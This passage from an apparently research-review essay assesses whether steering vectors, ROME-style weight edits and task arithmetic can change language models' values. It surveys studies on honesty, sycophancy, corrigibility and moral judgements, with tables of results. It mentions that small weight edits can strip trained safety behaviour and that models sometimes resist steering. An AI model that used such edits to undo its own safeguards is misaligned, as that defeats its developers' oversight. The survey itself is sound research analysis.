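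A low correlation between a model's statements and its choices doesn't prove that the statements are empty, since some of the gap comes from forcing the model to answer. Forced answers also don't prove that a preference exists, and Schwartz's questionnaire uses a six-point scale with no middle option. A vector that changes such answers may be acting on a model that was close to indifferent. Sadeghi and Becker's results on "I don't know" replies are consistent with this, since their vector mostly changed answers that already varied from one attempt to the next.

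Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt for the dilemmas. This seldom brought its choices closer to the ranking, and the choices of Claude models moved further from it. The experiment used prompting rather than activation steering, but it makes it harder to assume that changing a model's stated values will also change its choices.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares vectors that change a model's self-reported risk-taking with vectors that change its behaviour in risky tasks. The two sets point in different directions. The vectors that changed behaviour also depended largely on cues about quantity, such as a tendency to pick the larger amount. In a game where the larger bet is riskier, a model that favours large numbers will appear to favour risk. A test of whether its attitude to risk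 had changed would therefore have to include a game in which the smaller number is the riskier choice.

### Whether the vectors form a circle

Schwartz's circle allows a different kind of test. If a vector for achievement captures what achievement means, it should resemble the vector for power, a neighbouring value, and point away from the vector for universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, checked this with a version of the theory that has 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next. The predicted similarity between two vectors is

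cos(18° × number of steps between the two values)

which gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. They computed a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 and compared the actual similarities with the predicted ones.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before it was trained as an assistant, mean-difference vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory. Vectors built from sparse autoencoder features did slightly better, at 0.51, and the raw activations reached only 0.22. Abootorabi and colleagues also tested vectors fitted by gradient descent to produce the right outputs. Their correlations with the theory were between 0.03 and 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although they steered the target value about as well. Every method did worse in the assistant version, where the correlation for mean-difference vectors fell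 to 0.24.

The researchers then steered towards one value at a time and measured how often the model chose the answer that reflected each of the other 19 over a neutral alternative. Some vectors are stronger than others and some values are easier to move, so they subtracted both effects. With the mean-difference and autoencoder vectors, the remaining changes followed the circle, with neighbouring values gaining and opposing ones losing. The vectors fitted to outputs showed almost no such pattern. Two vectors can therefore look equally successful on the value they target but affect the other values quite differently, and a developer who tests only the target value won't see the difference.

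Rewording all the questions and answers did not remove the difference between the methods, so the vectors probably contain more than a few keywords. That does not show that the model has the value. The circle describes people, and it is presumably also present in what they write, where ambitious characters often like power too. A model that had only learned which values go together in human texts would have the same geometry without having those values. The circle is evidence that a vector captures what a value means, but not that the steered model acts on it. Abootorabi and colleagues measured only a choice between two written answers.

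### From 800 sentences to 1,360 dilemmas

A harder test of transfer is to build the edit from very simple material and try it on moral conflicts. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, does this for honesty. It uses 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word. One prompt begins "You are honest", the other begins "You are dishonest", and both continue with the same unrelated sentence. Clark stops the model before it answers, so the edit is based only on the internal difference that the one word makes.

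AntiPaSTO trains an adapter instead of using that difference as a steering vector. The adapter is a small set of adjustable numbers that rotate and rescale some of the model's weight matrices. Gradient descent tunes it until settings of +1 and −1 push the internal difference in opposite directions, while penalties keep the text coherent and the answers in order. Because gradient descent produces the change, AntiPaSTO is at best a borderline case of a direct edit. The developer also has to try both settings on some examples to find out which one means "honest".

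Clark tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which the model answers yes or no to a proposed action, such as reporting a colleague who uses company resources for a private project. Honesty competes with other values in these dilemmas. In a set of 145 where the conflict is direct, the other value was most often self-interest (52 dilemmas). Such trade-offs are relevant to whether steering changes a value or only its expression. Clark also added control questions that honesty should not affect, on arithmetic and on arbitrary preferences like a favourite colour, and counted how many answers flipped.

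| Model | Honesty answers flipped | Flipped the wrong way | Control answers flipped | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | 31.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.3% | 0.8% | 17.0% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2% | 3.0% | 19.2% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (best run) | 12.9% | 3.0% | 50.6% | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B (best run) | 51.2% | 8.4% | 67.9% | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-14B (best run) | 36.3% | 9.4% | 45.3% | 25.7 |

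The overall score runs from 0 to 100, rising with correct flips and falling with wrong or irrelevant ones. On Gemma-3-1B, telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, which is the basis for Clark's claim of a nearly sevenfold improvement. Ordinary steering vectors hardly transferred, scoring zero on every Gemma model and no more than 6.1 on any other model in the table. The version that did transfer needed gradient descent.

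In every model in the table, a larger share of the control answers flipped than of the honesty answers, which makes the result hard to read as a change in honesty. There is little reason to choose blue over red, so a slight push might flip that answer, and the same may be true of some dilemmas. For another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Clark reports average scores instead of flips. Moving the setting from one end to the other changed the honesty score by 0.8, the arithmetic score by 1.0 and the arbitrary-preference score by 1.6. The adapter seems to have changed a broad tendency that includes honesty.

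Steering can change a model's response very little. In one example, OLMo-3-7B-Think has to decide whether to tell the boss a white lie after arriving late from a party. It recommended the lie when Clark steered it towards honesty, when he steered it towards dishonesty and when he didn't steer it at all, and its reasoning began almost identically each time. Steering towards honesty made it slightly more inclined to lie than steering towards dishonesty did. Clark says the effects are subtler in this example than in the averages.

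The method also becomes less dependable in larger models. With its default settings, it beat simple prompting in models of up to 4 billion weights, though the margin in points was small at 4 billion. Above that size, most runs failed from their random starting points, and the table gives the best results Clark found in a limited search. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the best run scored less than half as much as prompting. Clark regards this as an engineering problem that better starting points could solve. The good results at 12 and 14 billion weights show that size alone is not the obstacle, but they don't show that a developer could rely on the edit.

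### Character traits and choices about money

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are mean-difference vectors for character traits such as malice and sycophancy. An automated procedure turns a description of the trait into questions and contrasting instructions, and a language model rates how strongly the steered model's answers show the trait. A trait like malice is close to a value, since a malicious agent favours some outcomes over others. But the ratings apply to written replies, so a model could score high on malice just by writing like a film villain.

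*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) tests a steered model on decisions about money. In the Dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the offer. In the Ultimatum game, the other player may refuse, in which case neither gets anything. A selfish player who fears a refusal will also make a decent Ultimatum offer, so the Dictator game is the cleaner test of altruism. Adding a vector for altruism made both the model's language and its choices more generous. This is better evidence of a changed trade-off than a questionnaire, because the model gave up what the game defined as its own gain.

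Steering the model moderately away from altruism made its choices slightly more self-interested, but pushing harder raised its offers in both games. The paper suggests this happens because altruism and selfishness lie along different directions, so reducing altruism is not the same as increasing selfishness. With very strong steering, the model's stated reasons sometimes no longer matched its choice. A developer who read only those reasons would misjudge the effect of her edit.

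### Longer conversations and tasks

A value should also persist when someone argues against it. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and another model that played the user. They steered the assistant towards one of two conflicting values, such as security and self-direction, while the simulated user pressed for the same value or the opposite one. They tested three assistants, with 8 to 70 billion weights, and for each they tried two methods based on activation steering and two based on prompts.

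Before any steering, training had left all three assistants favouring self-direction over security and universalism over power. When steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value the assistant had initially favoured prevailed on average over the conversation in 39 of 48 combinations. This happened about as often when the user pushed towards that value as when steering did. Activation steering kept its direction better than prompting as the conversations went on, although in some directions it reduced the text to repetition.

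Liscio and colleagues measured values by applying a probe to the assistant's activations after each turn, with the steering switched off, rather than by judging the replies themselves. The probe was trained on texts that people had labelled with Schwartz's values. It was only moderately accurate on labelled text, and nobody checked its readings of the conversations against human judgement. The 39 cases therefore concern which value the conversation seemed to express, and the assistant never had to act on that value.

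None of these language-model studies steers a value and then follows the model through a multi-step task, such as booking a trip or managing a budget. Only the maze experiments trace an edited goal through a whole sequence of actions. Methods for this exist. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), for example, examines how values and preferences affect agents that operate websites, using logs of every action and reasoning step to measure the outcome, the route the agent took and how long it explored before settling on something. If a model were steered towards thrift, researchers could use such logs to check whether it compared prices without being asked, and whether it kept doing so when it slowed the task.

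## How reliably steering holds and what else it disturbs

Most steering results so far are averages over many questions, and an average can hide failures. Suppose a vector raises a model's honesty score by 2 points on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 point on 40 others. The average rises by 0.8, and a developer who looks only at the average won't know that her edit lowered the score on 40 percent of the questions.

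### Questions that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual questions as well as on average. They made vectors from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's persona, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the model's preference for the answer that shows the trait, plotted against the vector's strength. Every set had some questions where the line sloped downward, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the trait. In several sets, almost half the questions did.

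The format of the questions explained part of this variation. In the set on corrigibility, the vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B than when it was A, while in a set on self-awareness it was the other way round. Tan and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy, balancing the letters when they made the vectors, but the bias remained. In many sets, most of the variation was still unexplained. Braun and colleagues later found the same problem with all seven prompt styles they tested. Each vector worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions.

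Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors in conversations where a user or a system prompt encouraged or discouraged the trait. The vectors generally still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the original and new settings. This is a drawback for anyone trying to change a value, because the aim is to get behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

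A method that works in one model can also fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, favours possible next words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, based on the idea that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. The original DoLa results covered only the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models, with the best settings for each, using questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods. Accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three, including Qwen 2 72B, where it dropped from 44 to 39 percent.

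Inside the models, the researchers found that correct and incorrect answers tended to become likely at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers does little to tell them apart. DoLa concerns facts and adds no steering vector, but it is relevant here because design requires an explanation of why a method should work, and the one its inventors gave didn't hold beyond the few models they had tried.

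### Strength and competence

A developer would like each increase in the steering strength α to produce more of the trait. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models and three datasets in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*. For the standard mean-difference vector, the average rank correlation between strength and the intended effect was −0.12, which is close to no relationship. In Gemma 2 9B, on questions where the user states a preference, 76 percent of answers were honest at a moderate strength and 74 percent at a higher one. At the highest strength, fewer than 1 percent were honest, 45 percent were sycophantic, and the rest were refusals or some other answer.

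Chen and colleagues' own method multiplies activations instead of adding to them. It finds the 100 or 150 directions along which their paired sycophantic and honest examples vary most, then multiplies the part of the activation in those directions by β² and the rest by β. Its correlation was 0.92. Chen and colleagues describe the method by its observed effect and don't claim to know why it works.

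Even when steering changes a trait as intended, it may make the model worse at other things. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much steering a model can take before that happens. Raj made mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, corrigibility and survival instinct, in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Steering towards and away from each behaviour gave 56 combinations. For each one, he looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering the model's score by more than a fixed number of percentage points on any of three tests of knowledge and common sense. He then kept that strength fixed and repeated the measurements on new questions.

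| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed both retests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Steering changed behaviour more reliably than it preserved competence. With a budget of one point, the change in behaviour held up on new questions in 23 of the 24 cases, but most of the cases failed the test of competence. Some of those failures may reflect small samples, because Raj's criterion requires the whole margin of error to lie within the budget. Across all the settings he chose, steering raised the probability of the targeted answer by 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the steering vectors clearly carry information about the behaviour.

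Protecting performance on three tests did not prevent losses elsewhere. At the three-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage grew with the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream (rank correlation 0.82).

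Raj then had the models write freely instead of choosing an answer. Sycophancy scores went down and up as intended, but scores for hallucination, which means making things up, rose whether he added or subtracted the vector.

### Why strong steering breaks a model

The later layers were trained on activations that texts produce. Strong enough steering gives them a vector unlike any of those, and nothing in training determined what they should do with it. In the earlier example with two numbers, flattery ranged from 0 to 3 in the texts. Steering with α = 10 would turn the activation (1,1) into (21,−9), raising flattery to seven times the highest level in the texts. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that additive steering may produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model.

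Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove something related. Under their assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation some prompt would produce is zero. The assumptions are that

- the model's weights started as random draws from a continuous distribution;
- training took a finite number of steps;
- the functions inside the network are smooth in a strict mathematical sense (real-analytic);
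- the computer works with exact numbers and doesn't round them.

Only a limited number of prompts fit into a model, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a random vector to one of these points would almost never give another, just as adding a random decimal to a whole number would almost never give another whole number. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a mean-difference vector almost surely doesn't either, even though the vector comes from the same model's activations and might therefore line up with them. They also show that a vector built to imitate another prompt at one token will almost surely fail to match that prompt at the next.

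The theorem doesn't explain why strong steering does more damage than weak steering, because it applies to steering of any strength. Similarly, adding 0.001 to a whole number gives a number that isn't whole, just as adding 0.5 does. The damage presumably depends on how far the steered state is from ordinary ones, but Mishra and colleagues leave steered states that nearly match ordinary ones to future work.

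Their experiments used three models of 0.5 to 1 billion weights. A search that recovers a prompt from its activations, token by token, succeeded on unsteered activations but failed at the first token on every steered one. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each step instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered behaviour. A developer therefore can't assume that a model steered towards honesty is in the same internal state as one prompted to be honest, or that tests of the prompted model will apply to the steered one.

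### Effects on traits nobody targeted

Anthropic's study covered 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. On Anthropic's scale of steering strength, the model's general knowledge held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Even within that range, features had effects that their names didn't suggest. Turning up a feature called "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percent, compared with about 4 percent for a feature about immigration itself.

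The researchers point out that turning up a feature that is active when people discuss bias does not necessarily make a model less biased. But steering with two features, one for neutrality and one for considering several perspectives, reduced bias in all nine social categories tested, with little loss of accuracy.

A vector can affect a second trait without being faulty. In Abootorabi and colleagues' work on Schwartz's circle, a vector that also raised neighbouring values was the better one, because related values go together. Opinions on abortion and immigration may also go together in the texts a model learns from. But a developer who wanted to change only one of those opinions would still have changed both.

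When a model is steered against sycophancy, a side effect can look like success. The model might stop flattering people because it now corrects their mistakes, or because it now contradicts everyone. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) distinguished these possibilities using 64 facts, each in one version where the user is wrong and another where the user is right. They steered two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, against sycophancy and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, the scores improved when the user was wrong. In three, they got worse when the user was right, which looks more like a habit of disagreeing than like honesty. A standard sycophancy test, with only mistaken users, would have counted all four as successes.

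Only Qwen had avoided this problem, and only on one of the two scores. When Luo and colleagues then had people rate answers that the models wrote themselves, the edit worked better in DeepSeek. Steering made DeepSeek give the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without a loss when the user was right. In Qwen the rise was less than 2 points. Because the two tests gave opposite results about which model the edit worked in, a developer would need both before claiming to have changed how a model treats the truth.

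Raj also steered each of his seven behaviours in turn and measured the effect on the other six. These side effects were modest. With a vector a fifth as long as the typical activation, an untargeted behaviour moved by about 3.6 percentage points on average at the most sensitive depth, a little before the middle of the network, and by less than half that at other depths. But they are hard for a developer to foresee from the vectors alone, because the similarity between two vectors only weakly predicted the direction of the effect (a correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size.

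### Compared with prompts and fine-tuning

These problems weigh much against steering only if the alternatives do better, so in practice the methods have to be compared on the same task. Prompts also fail on some inputs, and fine-tuning (training a finished model further) has side effects too. In a preliminary test, Anthropic found that prompts had about as many off-target effects on political answers as steering with features did.

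*AxBench* (2025) set up such a comparison with 500 concepts. It scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F), and combines the three in a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

AxBench rates each answer on whether it expresses the intended concept, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while an answer that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero. By this measure, simple baselines such as prompting beat sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues instead that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings at two layers of Gemma 2 9B and material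 from Stack Exchange forums. AxBench doesn't check for side effects other than loss of relevance or fluency.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety, social bias and truthfulness, and compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The table shows some results for the smaller model, which has 2 billion weights. The first three columns of numbers give changes on the 0–2 scales for English prompts. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

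| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Fine-tuning the model (fewer concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Trained steering at all layers (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
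| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly, and the prompt written by a language model was best on the other three measures. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect, no steering method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than that prompt without doing more damage. Full fine-tuning reduced relevance more than any other method in the table, so steering isn't the only method with side effects.

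The mean-difference vector, the only direct edit in the table, did worst on concept, fluency and transfer to other languages. A-PSR was trained by gradient descent on examples of the wanted behaviour to adjust its strength at each token. Methods with this kind of training generally had better trade-offs than those without it, so reliability in these tests came mostly from adding selection for the wanted behaviour. Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it adjusts a method according to its effect on behaviour, which doesn't happen when a direction is computed from averages.

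These comparisons concern concepts from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, most of which are closer to topics than to values. The ranking is less one-sided when the target is closer to a value. In Chen and colleagues' study, worked examples in the prompt reduced sycophancy by at most 13.4 points on average, the standard vector by 13.2, and the study's own scaling method by 15.4. The correlation between strength and effect was 0.46 for the worked examples, which made them more predictable than the vector but less predictable than the scaling method. Steering also lasted better than prompting in Liscio and colleagues' conversations. When a prompt has reached its limit, a developer can still increase the steering strength further if she accepts the damage.

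### Recovery, detection and a forecast

Some models partly undo steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to push models off their assigned task. In 3.8 percent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task. Smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models did this less often. The researchers found 26 features that seem to contribute, and switching them off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25 percent. They note that such recovery could protect a model against malicious steering but could also undo steering meant to make it safer.

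A model that can detect a steering vector can't necessarily resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to report whether someone was steering them and towards what. The best model detected steering 95.5 percent of the time on concepts that weren't in the training data, with no false alarms on unsteered text. Yet after this training, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points easier to steer on a set of factual questions.

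*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay, forecasts that as models become more capable, the range of steering strengths that have a lasting effect without ruining the output will narrow until nothing is left. Its author tested this informally on Gemma 3 models of several sizes, asking what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering with the difference between "owl" and "hawk". The smaller models could be pushed into answering "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent first.

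The test used one simple kind of vector and a few questions. In the comments, the author attributes much of the difficulty to the choice of target, since a specific false fact may be unusually hard to steer towards, and suspects that larger models recall facts in more redundant ways. If so, the result is weak evidence about values. One commenter objects that steering methods may improve along with the models. The author agrees that they might, but replies that developers would then depend on finding a better method each time models improve.

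Other results don't yet show steering becoming less effective in larger or more capable models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, A-PSR had a slightly larger effect in the 9-billion-weight model than in the 2-billion one, with nearly the same side effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could still steer the rhymes of Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, about half the time. Recovery in 3.8 percent of cases doesn't yet establish a trend, but it is a reason to repeat McKenzie and colleagues' experiment on newer models.

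### Unreliability and design

A steering vector that fails on a third of its inputs could still be designed, in the same way that a footbridge that sways alarmingly on its opening day was designed. The bridge's engineers chose its structure because they understood, imperfectly, what it would do. How often an edit fails is a measure of its quality, not of whether it was designed. DoLa was based on a theory of the mechanism, yet it seldom worked outside the models it was first tried on. An edit can also work well without such a theory, since Chen and colleagues controlled sycophancy precisely but offered no account of the mechanism.

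These failures do suggest limits in developers' understanding, though. Someone who knew what a corrigibility vector does in the later layers would have predicted that the letter labelling the answer matters, but Tan and colleagues discovered this only by testing. Nobody seems to have expected that subtracting a hallucination vector would produce more hallucination. So far, developers can predict a vector's average effect fairly well, but they predict its effect on a particular question or a neighbouring trait rather badly.

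Unreliability is a bigger problem for the claim that an edit produced a value. A vector that shifts the model's answers the wrong way on almost half the questions in a set hasn't given the model a stable disposition.

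## Editing weights to change what a model does

A steering vector works only while the software keeps adding it. Editing some of the model's weights changes its behavior from then on, which sounds closer to giving it a stable disposition. Researchers make these edits in two main ways. They rewrite a single association inside one layer, or they train copies of the model, subtract one set of weights from another and add the difference to the original.

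### A layer as a lookup table

The best-known method for rewriting an association is rank-one model editing, or ROME. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test a theory about where language models store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward steps contributed far more to that recovery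 than attention did.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers work like a lookup table. The subject's name goes in, and facts about the subject come out. The lookup itself is a multiplication: the step computes a list of numbers, the key k, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get an output v. (Programmers call v a value, which has nothing to do with values like honesty.) To change a fact, a developer needs a new matrix that returns the output v* for the subject's key k* and changes the other outputs as little as possible. ROME computes it as

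W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The symbols mean the following:

- W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one.
- k* is the subject's key, which Meng and colleagues average over short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v* is the new output, and v* − Wk* is the gap between it and the current one.
- C records which keys ordinary text produces. It adds up k times kᵀ over many keys from Wikipedia, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
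- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a whole matrix, while a row times a column gives one number, so the divisor is a single number. It scales the change so that W′k* equals v* exactly.

The formula is plain algebra, but it needs v*, the list of numbers that means "is in Paris", and nobody knows how to write that list by hand. ROME finds it by gradient descent, so even this edit involves some optimisation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to another kind of network, also explains this step. The search adjusts the output until the model completes the prompt with the new answer. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same sort of thing.

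### A worked example

Suppose keys and outputs each have two numbers, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The subject's key is k* = (1,0), and the developer wants the output v* = (0,1). The gap is (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1) and the divisor is 1, so W′ has the rows (0,0) and (1,1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited subject | (1,0) | (0,1) |
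| (0,1), no overlap with it | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (0.6,0.8), some overlap | (0.6,0.8) | (0,1.4) |

The edit changes the output for the subject's key exactly as intended and doesn't change the output for the key at right angles to it. But the third key overlaps with the subject's key, so its output shifts in the same direction by 0.6 times as much.

The matrix C can reduce this damage. Suppose the sample of ordinary text contained (0.6,0.8) nine times and the other two keys once each. The formula would then give about (0.51,0.89) for the overlapping key, much closer to the original. However, (0,1), which the first version left unchanged, would now give (0.64,0.36). The formula protects common keys by letting rare ones change more. That is reasonable for facts but perhaps not for values, because the situations that test a model's honesty may rarely appear in Wikipedia.

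Edits can also interfere with one another. In the first version of the example, the developer might repair the third key with a second edit that restores its output to (0.6,0.8). The repair works, but the subject she edited first now gives (0.36,0.64) instead of (0,1), and the unedited key (0,1) gives (0.48,0.52). Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to keep them apart, but hundreds of edits create more chances for overlap. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) describes a similar problem in transformers whose weights an AI agent wrote, where edits did not reliably stay local.

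### What follows from an edited fact

Meng and colleagues used ROME, their weight-editing method, to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more likely than the false one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. ROME was much more selective than ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, which reduced this figure to 40.4 percent.

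Even so, editing a fact doesn't determine many of its implications. If a developer edits the sentence "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" the same way, and changing that answer takes another edit. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, though they hadn't specified anything about vaccines. The model presumably filled in the consequences from what it had learned in training about medical researchers. A value consists largely of such consequences, so a developer who edited a value would leave most of its content to training.

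### Editing moral judgements

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied the same method to moral judgements. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 300 specific actions for each of four ethical theories, and replaced a conventional judgement of each action with an odd one. For example, an edit would change what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They edited GPT-2 XL and measured how often the new word became the model's first choice.

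| Method | Original sentence | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Passing matching questions to a second model (SERAC) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Worked examples in the prompt (IKE) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

ROME's edits still worked with a new verb but not with a new description of the action. Ripa and Davies say this is probably because the key comes from the words for the action. "Bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key from "cheating", so the lookup doesn't find the new entry. A person who had come to admire cheating would recognise it under either description.

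LoRA did so much better that Ripa and Davies suspect moral reasoning is spread across more of a model's weights than facts are. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Meng and colleagues' reworded prompts still name Pierre Curie, so the key stays much the same. Edits to facts might do just as badly if the prompt described him without naming him. Ripa and Davies also edited their software's default layer without doing any tracing of their own, so they had no evidence that it held moral judgements.

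Edits seem to reach further in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,001 moral scenarios and edited nine open-weight models. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can give teammates credit or exaggerate their own part. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were highly effective at moving the models towards either the good or the bad answer. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many associations at once, did about as well in additional tests. A single edit also changed how often a model gave the morally correct answer in other scenarios. Small weight edits can also remove safety behaviour that a developer trained into a model.

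The change in other scenarios looks more like a changed value than anything in CounterMoral does. But Huang and colleagues define a successful edit as one that leaves the model's responses to all other inputs unchanged, so by their definition the wider shift is an off-target effect, and ROME's formula gives a developer no reason to expect it. The model may also just have become more likely to call things acceptable, which would lower its score on many of the scenarios because they are balanced between right and wrong answers. This wouldn't so easily explain a rise in correct answers after a well-meaning edit.

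The evidence also doesn't show whether editing a model's judgements changes its actions. Huang and colleagues edited judgements in some datasets and chosen actions in another. Both kinds of edit worked about equally well, but a model edited to condemn cheating might still cheat when given the chance. All the tests were in text, and most asked for a verdict or a choice in one reply.

### Subtracting trained models

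Weight arithmetic needs no theory about where a model keeps anything. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on some task and compute

task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

edited weights = original weights + λ × task vector

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, as α does in steering. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.56, its entry in the task vector is 0.06. With λ = 1, the developer gets the fine-tuned model. With λ = −1, she lowers the weight to 0.44 and moves the model away from what it learned in fine-tuning.

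Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic text it wrote from 4.8 to 57 percent. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8 percent and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered it to 1.8 percent, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Avoiding toxic language is closer to a style than to a value. *Personality Vector* (2025) gets a little closer to values by applying the method to the Big Five personality traits, using vectors from models fine-tuned on dialogues that express each trait.

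In 2025, Fierro and Roger introduced a variant called contrastive weight steering. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. What the two copies have in common largely cancels out, as with a mean-difference vector, but here the difference comes from training.

A task vector is the sum of the steps that gradient descent took during fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) derives that, early in fine-tuning, the vector points opposite to the average gradient. Adding the vector to a model's weights is a direct edit, but training on examples of the behaviour determined every number in it, which is an important limit on what the edit shows about design. The developer chooses the examples and the strength of the edit, and she needn't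 know what any of the changed weights does.

### Refusing the right requests

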